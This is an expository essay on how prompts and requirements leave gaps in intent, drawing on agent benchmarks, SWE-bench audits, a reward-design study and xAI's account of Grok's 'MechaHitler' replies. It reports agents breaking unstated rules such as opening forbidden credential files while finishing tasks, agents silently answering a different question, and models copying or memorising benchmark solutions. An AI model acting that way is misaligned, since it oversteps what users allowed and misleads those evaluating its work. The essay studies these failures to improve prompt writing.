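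Saying important things twice in different forms can help a model when one version is unclear. One HumanEval problem requires inserting a number between every two neighbouring items of a list. Akli and colleagues weakened this to inserting the number "into the input list", but the example underneath still showed where it belonged. An example can also convey what its author never thought to state. A manager who writes a sample summary for the hotel's prompt will probably write "a guest on the third floor reports a smell of gas", without a name, because that is how such notices look. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends several varied examples, since a model may also copy features that the author didn't intend.

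### When the task succeeds and the rule fails

An author can inspect a finished program or product description, but an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by using software tools, also does things along the way that its final output may not show. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when parts of their instructions are unclear or missing. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or compiling a sales report, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the other six each made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it must not open.

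The researchers ran five models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its information and executes its tool calls. They ran everything three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored completion (whether the agent produced the right result by the required steps) separately from compliance with the constraints.

| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Both |
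|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An unclear goal usually stops the task, so the author finds out. Unclear context also stops most tasks, and it makes the agent process far more text while it searches for the right inputs. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every task they finished.

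The finished work can look perfect even though the agent broke a rule. In the directory task, an agent that sets all the permissions correctly still fails on compliance if it opens a forbidden credentials file. An author who checks only the permissions sees a success and takes it as confirmation that the instructions were clear.

The 73-point drop doesn't measure disobedience, because in the missing versions nobody had told the agents the rules that Huang and colleagues scored them against. The researchers also deliberately made the forbidden tools available. The 4.7% is how often an agent happened to follow an unstated rule. The ambiguous versions are more informative about ordinary prompts, because they gave the agent some wording to go on, and compliance still fell by more than half.

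*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tests eight leading models as coding agents on tasks where every missing requirement can be discovered from the code or from how the program behaves, so it is fair to expect the models to find them. Their success rates were still 53 to 67 points lower with partial instructions than with full ones, and feedback over four submissions didn't close the gap. In 100 real coding sessions, about half (52%) of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project.

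How well a model followed complete instructions did not predict how well it handled incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller sibling Luna had the highest success rates in AM-Bench when the instructions were complete. When results were averaged over the six incomplete versions, they ranked fourth and fifth out of five models.

### Why the model doesn't ask

A colleague might ask about an unclear instruction, but models often don't, even when they can tell that it is unclear. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But the models almost always answered if they were just given the question. Even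 those most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and supplying background passages made them ask less.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than those figures imply. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct answers came from overusing that label. The models were old, too, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes the gap, because human raters tend to reward direct answers, but they did not test this.

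Studies of agents have found similar behaviour. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) found that agents that build websites tend to treat an incomplete request as complete and write extra code to make up for what is missing. Irrelevant material in the request did less damage than missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes research agents that return a well-referenced answer to a broader or different question than the user meant, usually with no sign that anything was missing. The references make it harder to notice that the question has changed.

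OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. Some customers find this inconvenient, and the guide offers them wording that tells the model to infer what the user wants and proceed. An author who adds that wording to a prompt gives up the model's questions, which are one of the few signals that the prompt has a gap.

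Agents also tend to ask questions in the wrong places. The agents in AM-Bench received no replies, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by assigning each run that asked a question the average result of the fully specified runs. Estimated success rose by 15.3 points when the goal was unclear but by only about 3 when the constraints were unclear. Agents mostly asked when they could not proceed, and an unclear constraint rarely stops anyone.

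Besides, the hotel's prompt runs every hour with nobody there to answer questions, so it is more useful to have the model record its assumptions. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic does this with coding agents, as he explains in the company's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026). He tells the agent to keep a log of its decisions, and to choose the cautious option and note the change when an unforeseen case forces it off the plan. But the log can only include choices that the agent recognised as choices, so it would omit the decision to open a file if the agent missed the possibility that a rule forbade it.

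### The same prompt under a newer model

Developers' prompting guides show how differently successive versions of a model can treat the same words. In 2025 Anthropic told customers that they might have to ask Claude 4 models explicitly for the "above and beyond" effort that earlier models gave without being asked. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* describes that model as more literal than its predecessors, so it may apply "be brief" more strictly. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts literally and thoroughly.

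According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next by itself, particularly at low effort settings. It is better than earlier models at finding bugs in code, yet a team that upgrades to it may see fewer bugs reported if their prompt contains a phrase such as "only report high-severity issues". The new model may investigate just as thoroughly and find the minor bugs, but leave them out as the prompt requires. Older models followed the instruction less strictly, which was perhaps closer to what the team wanted.

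The team had presumably read its prompt many times and found nothing wrong with it. The older model had compensated for the flawed wording by following it loosely, and the good results made the wording look right. The same could happen with "Only alert the duty manager to urgent ones". If the old model passed on a leaking boiler that was not quite urgent, the manager may have concluded that "urgent" covered leaking boilers. For code review, Anthropic advises describing the threshold concretely, for instance as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour or a failed test, and avoiding words like "important".

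However, models haven't become steadily more literal with each release, and some of the advice is now to specify less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* discourages customers from carrying over every instruction from older prompts, because detailed steps that helped earlier models can make this one mechanical. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that one brief instruction now works as well as a list of cases, and that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower output quality. Fable 5 also sometimes does things nobody requested, such as drafting an e-mail, so authors may need to state limits that Opus 4.8 didn't require. GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in any file it can read, so a forgotten line can start to matter after an upgrade, and OpenAI strongly recommends checking those files.

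Not every new version brings such a change. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that customers' Fable 5 prompts should perform well unchanged. The guides are also written by the companies that sell the models, and they give few measurements. But they agree with what Yang and colleagues measured on GPT-4o and Llama, and Anthropic advises customers to treat any technique that names a specific model as measured on that model and to retest it before using it on another. An author can't determine what a prompt will do by studying its wording alone.

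### Giving the reason along with the rule

Both companies increasingly recommend explaining what an instruction is for. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that says "NEVER use ellipses". The better version explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A model given this reason can also avoid other things the author didn't list that the engine can't pronounce. For longer work with Fable 5, Anthropic suggests telling the model what the larger task is, who it is for and what the result will enable them to do.

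Anthropic and OpenAI have applied the same idea to their model specifications. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, although it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's revised Model Spec of October 2026 organises its guidance around five values and drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Under the revised document, an instruction is ordinarily the clearest signal of what a person values, which allows for the signal to be imperfect.

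Giving the reason for an instruction can close a gap that the author hasn't noticed. If the hotel manager adds "The summary goes up on a screen in the staff room, so that each shift knows what needs fixing", a model has grounds for leaving out guests' names, and perhaps also a remark about a guest's medical condition, even if the manager thought of neither. This is an advantage over adding more rules, because each rule covers only what its author foresaw. The guides don't report how large the advantage is.

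But the same person writes the rules and the reasons, and the same knowledge makes both seem clear to them. A reason can also be ambiguous or incomplete. "We don't want to wake the duty manager for nothing" sounds like a helpful reason for the rule about urgent complaints, but it could lead a model to wait when one guest reports a faint smell at two in the morning that might be gas. The manager who wrote it would never have meant that, and so would be unlikely to notice that the sentence allows it.

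It is also easy for authors to leave out their reasons, because the reasons seem obvious to them. Shihipar uses the term "unknown knowns" for things so obvious to him that he would never write them down but would recognise if he saw them. The manager may think it obvious that guests can see the staff-room screen whenever the door is open, and so write a prompt that mentions the screen but not the door.

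## How often do such gaps survive, and how much harm do they do?

In December 2007 a contractor began building a data-processing system from a specification of 279 requirements in Dutch. The contractor had estimated that the work would take 10,000 hours. By May 2009 some 80 people had spent more than 40,000 hours on it, and an independent test team had found over 100 faults that blocked acceptance. The project was cancelled. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of the faults.

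People often blame failed software projects on ambiguous requirements, with little data to support the claim. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, checked this explanation for one failed project. They gave a sample of 102 requirements to three experienced engineers who knew nothing about the project. Each engineer spent two and a half days writing down the most fitting interpretation of every requirement. The three then compared notes and had to support each difference with an argument or an example. They agreed on 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41, and had three of the remaining 25.

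De Bruijn and Dekkers traced 40 of the most serious faults to their causes. They picked five that looked like the result of ambiguity and drew the other 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of a requirement, the testers rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement. Only one fault met these conditions. The requirement was to finish batch jobs "within a reasonable time frame", and the contractor never learned what the customer considered reasonable. One engineer spent about three months, or 550 hours, making the jobs faster, which is less than 2% of the project's overrun.

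### The case against worrying

The testers and developers hardly ever clashed over what a requirement meant, even though almost everything about this project favoured finding such clashes. The specification was highly ambiguous, the project failed, and the researchers had made sure to include the most suspicious faults. The testers also had little contact with the developers and worked from the original document, so the two groups could easily have read it differently.

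A random sample can miss a rare ambiguity that does enormous damage. Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, raise this objection to de Bruijn and Dekkers and to a second case study, by Philippo and colleagues, which had reached the same conclusion. They therefore looked for the worst cases, concentrating on kinds of ambiguity that many people don't know about and so never bring up in discussion. They call these persistent ambiguities.

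Ribeiro's thesis describes the search in detail. She went through 277 pages of specifications from three finished projects at one company, whose engineers had already inspected the documents several times. She found 18 persistent ambiguities. Eleven involved words such as "this", six involved plurals or "all", and one involved "only". Context resolved nearly all the other potential ambiguities. For example, the documents contained 1,462 plurals and words like "all" and "each", and only six were ambiguous.

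Ribeiro ranked the ambiguities by the damage they could do and showed four of the most dangerous to the projects' chief requirements engineers. One was a "this" with five possible readings, which affected how the software carried out a process. The engineers hadn't noticed any of the four. But everyone on each team had settled on the same reading without realising there was a choice, and no expensive damage had followed. Ribeiro concludes that on these projects, ignoring the ambiguities would have cost less than looking for them.

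Researchers have also measured the harm done by one habit of wording, the passive voice, and found it to be small. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) describes an experiment in which 15 students each drew domain models from seven requirements. A domain model is a diagram of the people and things a system deals with and the relationships among them. Students who received the requirements in the passive voice, which can leave out who does what, missed more relationships, but the number of people or things they missed did not differ significantly. According to *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024), three studies of the question point to a slight negative effect.

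An author could reasonably conclude from this that readers resolve most ambiguities correctly, even when nobody notices them, and that looking for the rest takes more effort than it saves.

### What the one fault in forty leaves out

The count covers only ambiguity, and omissions were far more common. For five of the 40 faults, de Bruijn and Dekkers could find no requirement. They had attributed another 27 to incorrect programming because the contractor had acknowledged them as mistakes. When they looked more closely at 13 of those, they found that nine had no requirement either. The testers had asked for something the document didn't mention, and the contractor had agreed because it seemed reasonable. So at least 14 of the 40 faults concerned something missing from the text. Not all of these were intent gaps, since some were comments on design choices that the customer had left to the contractor.

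Ribeiro's result rests on four ambiguities. Even if half of all persistent ambiguities did serious damage, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four did. She chose them because they looked dangerous, which strengthens the result, but she judged the danger as an outsider to the business. The company was also known for taking requirements seriously, and she calls for studies elsewhere.

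Repairing ambiguous requirements may take less work than the case against worrying about them implies. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five in about half a day, and when they repeated the test, readers agreed on four of them. The rewritten versions were nearly twice as long, but the readers had no trouble with them. If the sample was typical, about 180 of the 279 requirements had more than one reading, and rewriting them all at that pace would have taken some 18 working days. That estimate excludes checking the new wording with the customer, who would still have had to specify what speed was acceptable.

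The engineers in both studies also had help that a language model doesn't get. The contractor knew from the start that the specification was unclear, and held workshops with the customer to clarify it. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a document with a better reputation could do more harm, because developers would be less inclined to question it. Ribeiro attributes her teams' shared interpretations to continual discussion and knowledge of the business. One chief engineer attributed them to experience or common sense.

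A model has a good deal of common sense from what it has read, but it was not part of the discussions. In that respect it is more like the three outside engineers, who had only the text and read 66 of 102 requirements differently. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem for a model, because the engineers were looking for disagreements, and at least one they reported would probably have made no difference to the software. Still, the low rate of damage was found among people who had talked to each other and could ask questions, so it can't be assumed for a reader who has only the document.

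### Readers who missed the discussion

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes the prompt that a coding agent receives as effectively a software requirement. SWE-bench, a benchmark for such agents, comes close to a natural experiment on what happens when a requirement arrives without the discussion behind it. It uses real problem reports from open-source projects and the fixes that people wrote for them, often after working out the details in long exchanges. An agent gets the report and the program's code but not the exchange, and its fix counts only if it passes hidden tests from the original fix.

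OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks and flagged 38.3% of the descriptions as seriously underspecified. In one, a user pointed out that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the tests, an agent had to add a warning in the exact words that the project's contributors had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

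The 38.3% is high partly because three developers reviewed each task and OpenAI flagged it if any one of them saw a serious problem. The average reviewer must therefore have flagged between 13% of tasks (if no two reviewers flagged the same one) and 38% (if all three always agreed). OpenAI accepted losing some good tasks so that it could be confident about the rest. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

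Three experts had approved each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 of them (16%) still had serious faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model had not solved them reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4%.

Many of the faults were in the tests and had little to do with what anyone meant. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details, such as a specific function name, that the person reporting the problem would hardly have cared about. The 18.8% of tasks whose tests checked for functionality the description didn't mention are closer to an intent gap. For example, one fix addressed three reported problems in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often solved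 that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found that models sometimes succeeded even when the description gave them too little information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A memorized answer can hide a gap in the description, just as good defaults can hide one in a prompt.

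OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249. The causes included task descriptions that omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that were too strict or too weak. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space, but the hidden test expected two.

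The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the broken tasks that models passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes. The Decoder also reports that some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history.

The makers of SWE-Bench Pro tried to prevent underspecification by adding a list of requirements to each task description. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random tasks and found that these lists often went far beyond what an agent needed to pass, and prescribed details that nobody tested. A commenter on that essay who had audited the full set still judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. Length isn't a reliable substitute for discussion elsewhere either. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) compares specifications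 that different AI tools wrote for moving software to a new system. One had about 1,600 lines and another about 190, but the longer specifications did not consistently lead to better programs.

These percentages don't describe ordinary prompts, because the people who reported the problems were writing to colleagues and didn't know an agent would read their words. A prompt writer at least knows that the model will have only the prompt. But the audits do undermine the assumption that a text is complete because a team once worked from it successfully. A company makes that assumption when it pastes an old procedure into a system prompt.

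### Developers who send the same prompt again

Researchers at Google had a more direct view of authors and their prompts. Many of the company's programmers use a tool called Transform Code. They select some lines of a program, type a short instruction such as "simplify this", and accept or reject the change that a model proposes. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, analysed a month of its logs. (The study has since appeared under a new title, *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*.)

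In about 7% of roughly 100,000 requests, the developer sent exactly the same prompt again within ten minutes, for nearly the same lines of code. One developer did so 13 times. Developers who changed the prompt before trying again usually changed little.

Someone who thought the prompt was clear and the model had made a mistake would behave this way. But the logs don't record what developers were thinking, and Nam and colleagues instead suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against the likely benefit. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, and the model might do better the second time. After rejecting a change, developers most often started typing the code themselves.

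The researchers collected 72 unsatisfactory requests for which they also knew what change the developer had wanted. They took most of these changes from the code as it stood half an hour later, and the rest from corrections developers had submitted. A model compared each prompt with the desired change and listed what the prompt lacked, and three researchers sorted the results into five categories.

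| What the prompt left out | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector", without the type of vector |
| How to make the change | 28 | "replace with read -r-p", without the syntax for storing the user's input |
| What the developer was trying to achieve | 12 | "make it simpler", without the behaviour to preserve |
| Background about the rest of the code | 11 | "add" and the name of a library, without its location |
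| Where the change should apply | 6 | "surround values with #", without saying that this meant every function call in the selection |

Some cases belong to two categories. In five cases, the researchers saw nothing wrong with the prompt.

To try to separate bad prompts from bad performance by the model, the team showed a model the desired change, had it rewrite each prompt, and gave the new version to Transform Code. This produced the right result in 43 of the 72 cases. Among the other 29, some changes were too intricate to describe in a short prompt, and sometimes the tool couldn't make the change even with a perfect description. In a few cases, the tool's new proposal was arguably better than the developer's final version.

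The 43 cases probably overstate how often the developer was at fault, because someone who rewrites a prompt after seeing the answer can spell out things that a competent reader should have worked out. The researchers' tool, AutoPrompter, provides a partial check, because it is given only the prompt, the surrounding code and the first failed attempt. It improved the result in about 27% of the 33 cases set aside for testing. In those cases, Transform Code already had the missing information, but the model had failed to use it.

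All of these cases began with an unsatisfactory result, so they show what goes wrong in failed prompts but not how many prompts have gaps. The harm was also slight. A developer who asked for simpler code and got code that behaved differently could see the difference on the screen and reject it. That protection works only if the author looks at every result and the fault is visible. Agents in AM-Bench often finished the work correctly but broke a rule along the way, which the finished work may not reveal.

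### The same gap in a language without ambiguity

Authors can fail to say what they mean even in numbers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible, and a reward function determines how many points it gets in each situation. The function is a formula, so it has only one reading. For their 2023 paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in the field to write a reward function for a very simple task.

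The task takes place on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for a simulated creature to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose how many points to give for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They had an hour, could train as many creatures as they liked, and could earn a bonus if theirs did well. A simple correct answer was to give one point whenever the creature isn't hungry and nothing otherwise.

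Just over half of the experts (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to capture the task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions worked, compared with only 47% when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant gave the creature 1 point when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. The ranking looks sensible, but with these values the best strategy depends on how far the food is from the water. A creature that stays by the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.45 points per step without ever eating. If the food is three steps away, the creature reaches it before getting thirsty 73% of the time (0.9³), and by a rough calculation the trips earn about 0.67 points per step on average. If the food is nine steps away, the creature gets there before getting thirsty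 only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and the average falls to a little over 0.4, so the best strategy is to stay by the water and go hungry.

Booth and colleagues found the source of the mistake by asking participants to think aloud. Most (83%) assigned points by judging how good each situation was compared with the others. Only 30% mentioned that the points add up over time, although the learning program responds only to the total. The participants knew that being near the water was merely a step towards eating. They used points to express approval of that step, but the points didn't include the information that their approval was conditional.

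Testing did not reliably expose the problem. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained a creature, so a faulty function could do well in one trial and fail in the next. Participants also sometimes abandoned a good function after finding it. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, and found that 15 had earlier tried a function that performed much better with at least one standard learning method.

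A language model is better at inferring what an author meant than the system in this study. If told to keep the creature fed, it would be very unlikely to let the creature starve beside the water. The study also covers only one toy problem, and some participants were undergraduates who had taken a course. But the participants knew what they wanted, wrote in an unambiguous language, and could test their work as often as time allowed. About half still wrote something they didn't mean, which suggests that removing ambiguous words from a prompt would leave much of the problem in place.

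### Three lines in Grok's prompt

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". This is one of the few public failures for which a company has identified the prompt lines it blames.

According to xAI's statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, a software update accidentally added a set of retired instructions to Grok's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI's staff noticed objectionable replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

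To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. The retired set contained eleven instructions, and xAI blamed three:

- Grok was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok was to "understand the tone, context and language of the post", and "reflect that in your response".
- Grok was to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

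The second line looks like ordinary style advice. Its author presumably wanted Grok to answer a joke lightly and a serious question seriously. But "reflect" can mean either taking something into account or mirroring it, and "that" covers the tone and context of any post. In a hateful thread, mirroring the tone means writing something hateful. According to xAI, this line made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly or refusing. In its explanation, the company quoted the instruction as "follow the tone and context", which is the harmful reading.

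xAI says that the lines also led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to keep a reply engaging. None of the eleven instructions told Grok what to do if being engaging and being decent came into conflict. An author who pictures a friendly exchange about the news has no reason to think of that case.

The wording was only part of the failure. The first mistake was the update, since nobody intended Grok to receive these instructions. The model also matters. xAI stresses that the update had nothing to do with the underlying language model, but its experiments kept that model fixed and varied the text. They can show that the three lines caused Grok's bad behavior, but not that another model would have done the same. A model with firmer limits might have matched the tone of ordinary posts and refused to match the hateful ones. Musk came close to conceding this when he wrote that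 Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

There are also reasons to doubt that the three lines explain everything. xAI published no figures from its experiments, and a company has an interest in blaming code it has already removed. The Daily Dot reported that users had found strange replies going back to 5 July, two days before the update. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which an instruction to reflect the tone of a post doesn't easily explain. *No Grok No* suggests that some of Grok's political answers depended on which sources the chatbot happened to retrieve, and perhaps not on the prompt at all.

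xAI deleted the retired instructions and replayed the posts that had set Grok off, to confirm that it no longer responded as before. It also added checks before release and said that it would publish the chatbot's new system prompt.

A week after the incident, according to the programmer Willison's blog (2025), xAI described two further problems, this time with its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet because it had none, and found the jokes about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and looked up what Musk or xAI had said.

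No line in the prompt had called for either behaviour, so this time xAI had nothing to remove and added instructions instead. Willison quotes one telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another says that on questions about Grok itself, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Both instructions are easy to write after seeing the failure, but few authors would have thought beforehand to tell a chatbot how to handle a question about its surname.

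## Can authors learn to read their own text literally?

Reading a prompt literally means working out what its words allow, regardless of what the author meant. Asking "Is this clear?" doesn't help, because the text looks clear to anyone who knows what it is supposed to mean. Narrower questions can avoid this problem. The hotel manager can move "only" to another place in the sentence and check whether the meaning changes, without having to imagine a confused reader.

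Suppose the complaints prompt has grown to three sentences:

> Summarise all open complaints in one paragraph and only alert the duty manager to urgent ones. This must reach me by nine. Send no messages to staff between midnight and six.

### A procedure in seven steps

The steps for pronouns, "only" and plurals follow the advice of Berry and colleagues. The others look for vague terms, conflicts and omissions.

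1. List every instruction on its own line. The first sentence contains two, so the prompt has four. The manager can now compare them in pairs to look for conflicts. With *n* instructions there are *n(n − 1)/2* pairs, which is six here and 780 for a prompt with 40 instructions. One of the six is a conflict, between alerting the duty manager and sending no messages at night.
2. Replace each pronoun with whatever it refers to. "Urgent ones" becomes "urgent complaints", but "This" could refer to more than one thing. "Me" is a gap too, since nothing in the prompt identifies its author.
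3. Put "only" in every position it could take, and read each version. Berry and colleagues give the example "I only saw one movie today". By their rule, an airline passenger could say this after watching a film without paying for the headphones, although most people would take it to mean one film and no more.
4. For every plural, ask "each, or all together?" The manager wants one paragraph for all the complaints. But the question also applies to the alerts. If two complaints are urgent, the duty manager could get one message or two.
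5. Define the terms that decide what happens, using cases close to the boundary. A gas leak and a dripping tap are too easy to be of any use. A broken lock on a guest's door and a loud party at eleven are better tests of "urgent". "Open" needs a definition as well, because an engineer may have fixed the tap without anyone closing the complaint.
6. Look for the cheapest action that satisfies the words. "There are forty open complaints, mostly about noise" is a summary of all open complaints in one paragraph. Cutting a few words from each guest's message would also do, and would put the guests' names on the staff-room screen.
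7. Ask what should happen in cases the text doesn't mention. It helps to run the prompt twice in one's head, since an urgent complaint may still be open an hour later. There may also be no complaints at all, or no duty manager on shift.

After settling these points, the manager could write:

> Every hour, write a one-paragraph summary of all open complaints. A complaint is open until staff mark it as closed. For each complaint, give the room number and what needs fixing, but leave out guests' names. If no complaints are open, write "No open complaints". Alert the duty manager to urgent complaints only. A complaint is urgent if someone could be hurt or a guest cannot use or lock their room. Send exactly one alert for each urgent complaint, at any hour. If no duty manager is on shift, alert the hotel manager instead. Between midnight and six, send staff only these alerts. At eight each morning,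 e-mail the summary to the hotel manager as well.

This is about four times as long as the original. Yang and colleagues found that long lists of requirements have drawbacks of their own, so the manager might test the prompt and cut any requirement the model meets without being told.

The procedure also takes time. In the documents Ribeiro studied, an author who asked "each, or all together?" about every plural would have got a useful answer less than 1% of the time. A program with a word list can find the words quickly, but someone still has to judge them. Going through all seven steps by hand isn't much work for a three-sentence prompt.

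### Looking for mistakes in your own writing

The first four steps need little imagination, but the author still has to notice what is on the page. In 1993, psychologists tested the common belief that people overlook mistakes in their own writing. Participants spent half an hour writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later they looked for errors, such as "student like" for "student life", in their own essay or in somebody else's. Participants found fewer errors in their own essays than in other people's.

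Participants who first read a correct copy of the other person's essay found more errors in it than participants who had not seen it before, so knowing what a text should say does not explain why writers miss their own errors. After repeating the experiment with a two-week gap, the researchers concluded that writers probably have trouble because they are extremely familiar with the text, rather than because they wrote it. This is a reason to put a prompt aside for a few days before checking it.

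However, typing errors are easier to spot than intent gaps. An attentive reader can see that "student like" contains a wrong word, and knowing the intended sentence helps. "Only alert the duty manager to urgent ones" has no wrong word. Two weeks later, the manager who wrote it will have forgotten some of the phrasing but will still know that the alerts are for gas leaks and not for taps, so the sentence may well look as clear as it did on the first day.

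The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) recommends reading a draft aloud, based on an experiment that compared reading aloud with reading silently and with using a hard-to-read font. That experiment was also about catching errors. To catch a second meaning, an author should probably read the draft aloud in different tones, because varying the tone removed senders' overconfidence in Kruger and colleagues' e-mail study.

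### Trying to imagine the reader

Writers are often told to put themselves in the reader's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), tested whether taking another person's perspective helps people understand that person better. In 25 experiments, participants did tasks such as judging emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies and predicting their spouse's preferences. The researchers told some of them to adopt the other person's perspective as if they were that person. In a separate survey of 336 people, 68% predicted that this would improve accuracy.

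Taking the other person's perspective didn't make participants more accurate. If anything, they were less accurate overall, and in some experiments they were also more confident. They relied less on their own point of view, but what they replaced it with was no more accurate. Sometimes people do better by relying on their own view. Eyal and colleagues mention a 1987 experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their partner agreed with them completely.

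In the last of Eyal and colleagues' 25 experiments, participants became more accurate when they got the other person's perspective directly, in conversation, while imagining it again made no difference. The researchers conclude that people need new information about the other person, which thinking harder about what they already know doesn't supply.

None of these tasks involved checking a text, but the same explanation applies to an author who tries to imagine how a model will read a prompt. Imagining a reader gives the author no information about the model. The manager who pictures a pedant may rewrite sentences that every model understands, or may picture a sensible colleague instead and keep a sentence that a newer model will follow too literally.

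*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reports four experiments in which participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Relying less on their own knowledge didn't improve their estimates, because they had few clues to what novices know. Pohl and Hell also found in 1996 that explicit warnings to avoid the curse of knowledge did not weaken it.

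OpenSesame, an online-course company, describes a 1999 experiment in which Pamela Hinds asked people to estimate how long a beginner would need to learn tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message on a mobile phone. Experts underestimated the time, and the more expert they were, the more they underestimated it. Hinds asked some experts to recall learning the skill themselves and gave others a list of problems that beginners often have, but neither approach improved their estimates.

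According to OpenSesame, the experts could still divide the task into as many steps as the beginners did, and went wrong only in judging how hard each step would be. This suggests that when authors review a prompt, listing its instructions is much easier than judging which ones a reader will get wrong. Authors should rely on that judgment as little as possible.

*The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with expertise were too confident in their ability to explain things, as were educated people on topics close to their own field of study. Giving a full explanation made them less sure of themselves, and they were surprised by the limits of their understanding. The hotel manager could try this by writing out, message by message, what should happen on a night with two urgent complaints. If the manager gets stuck at the second message, the gap is in what the manager intended, and rewording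 won't fix it.

### Practice in stating requirements

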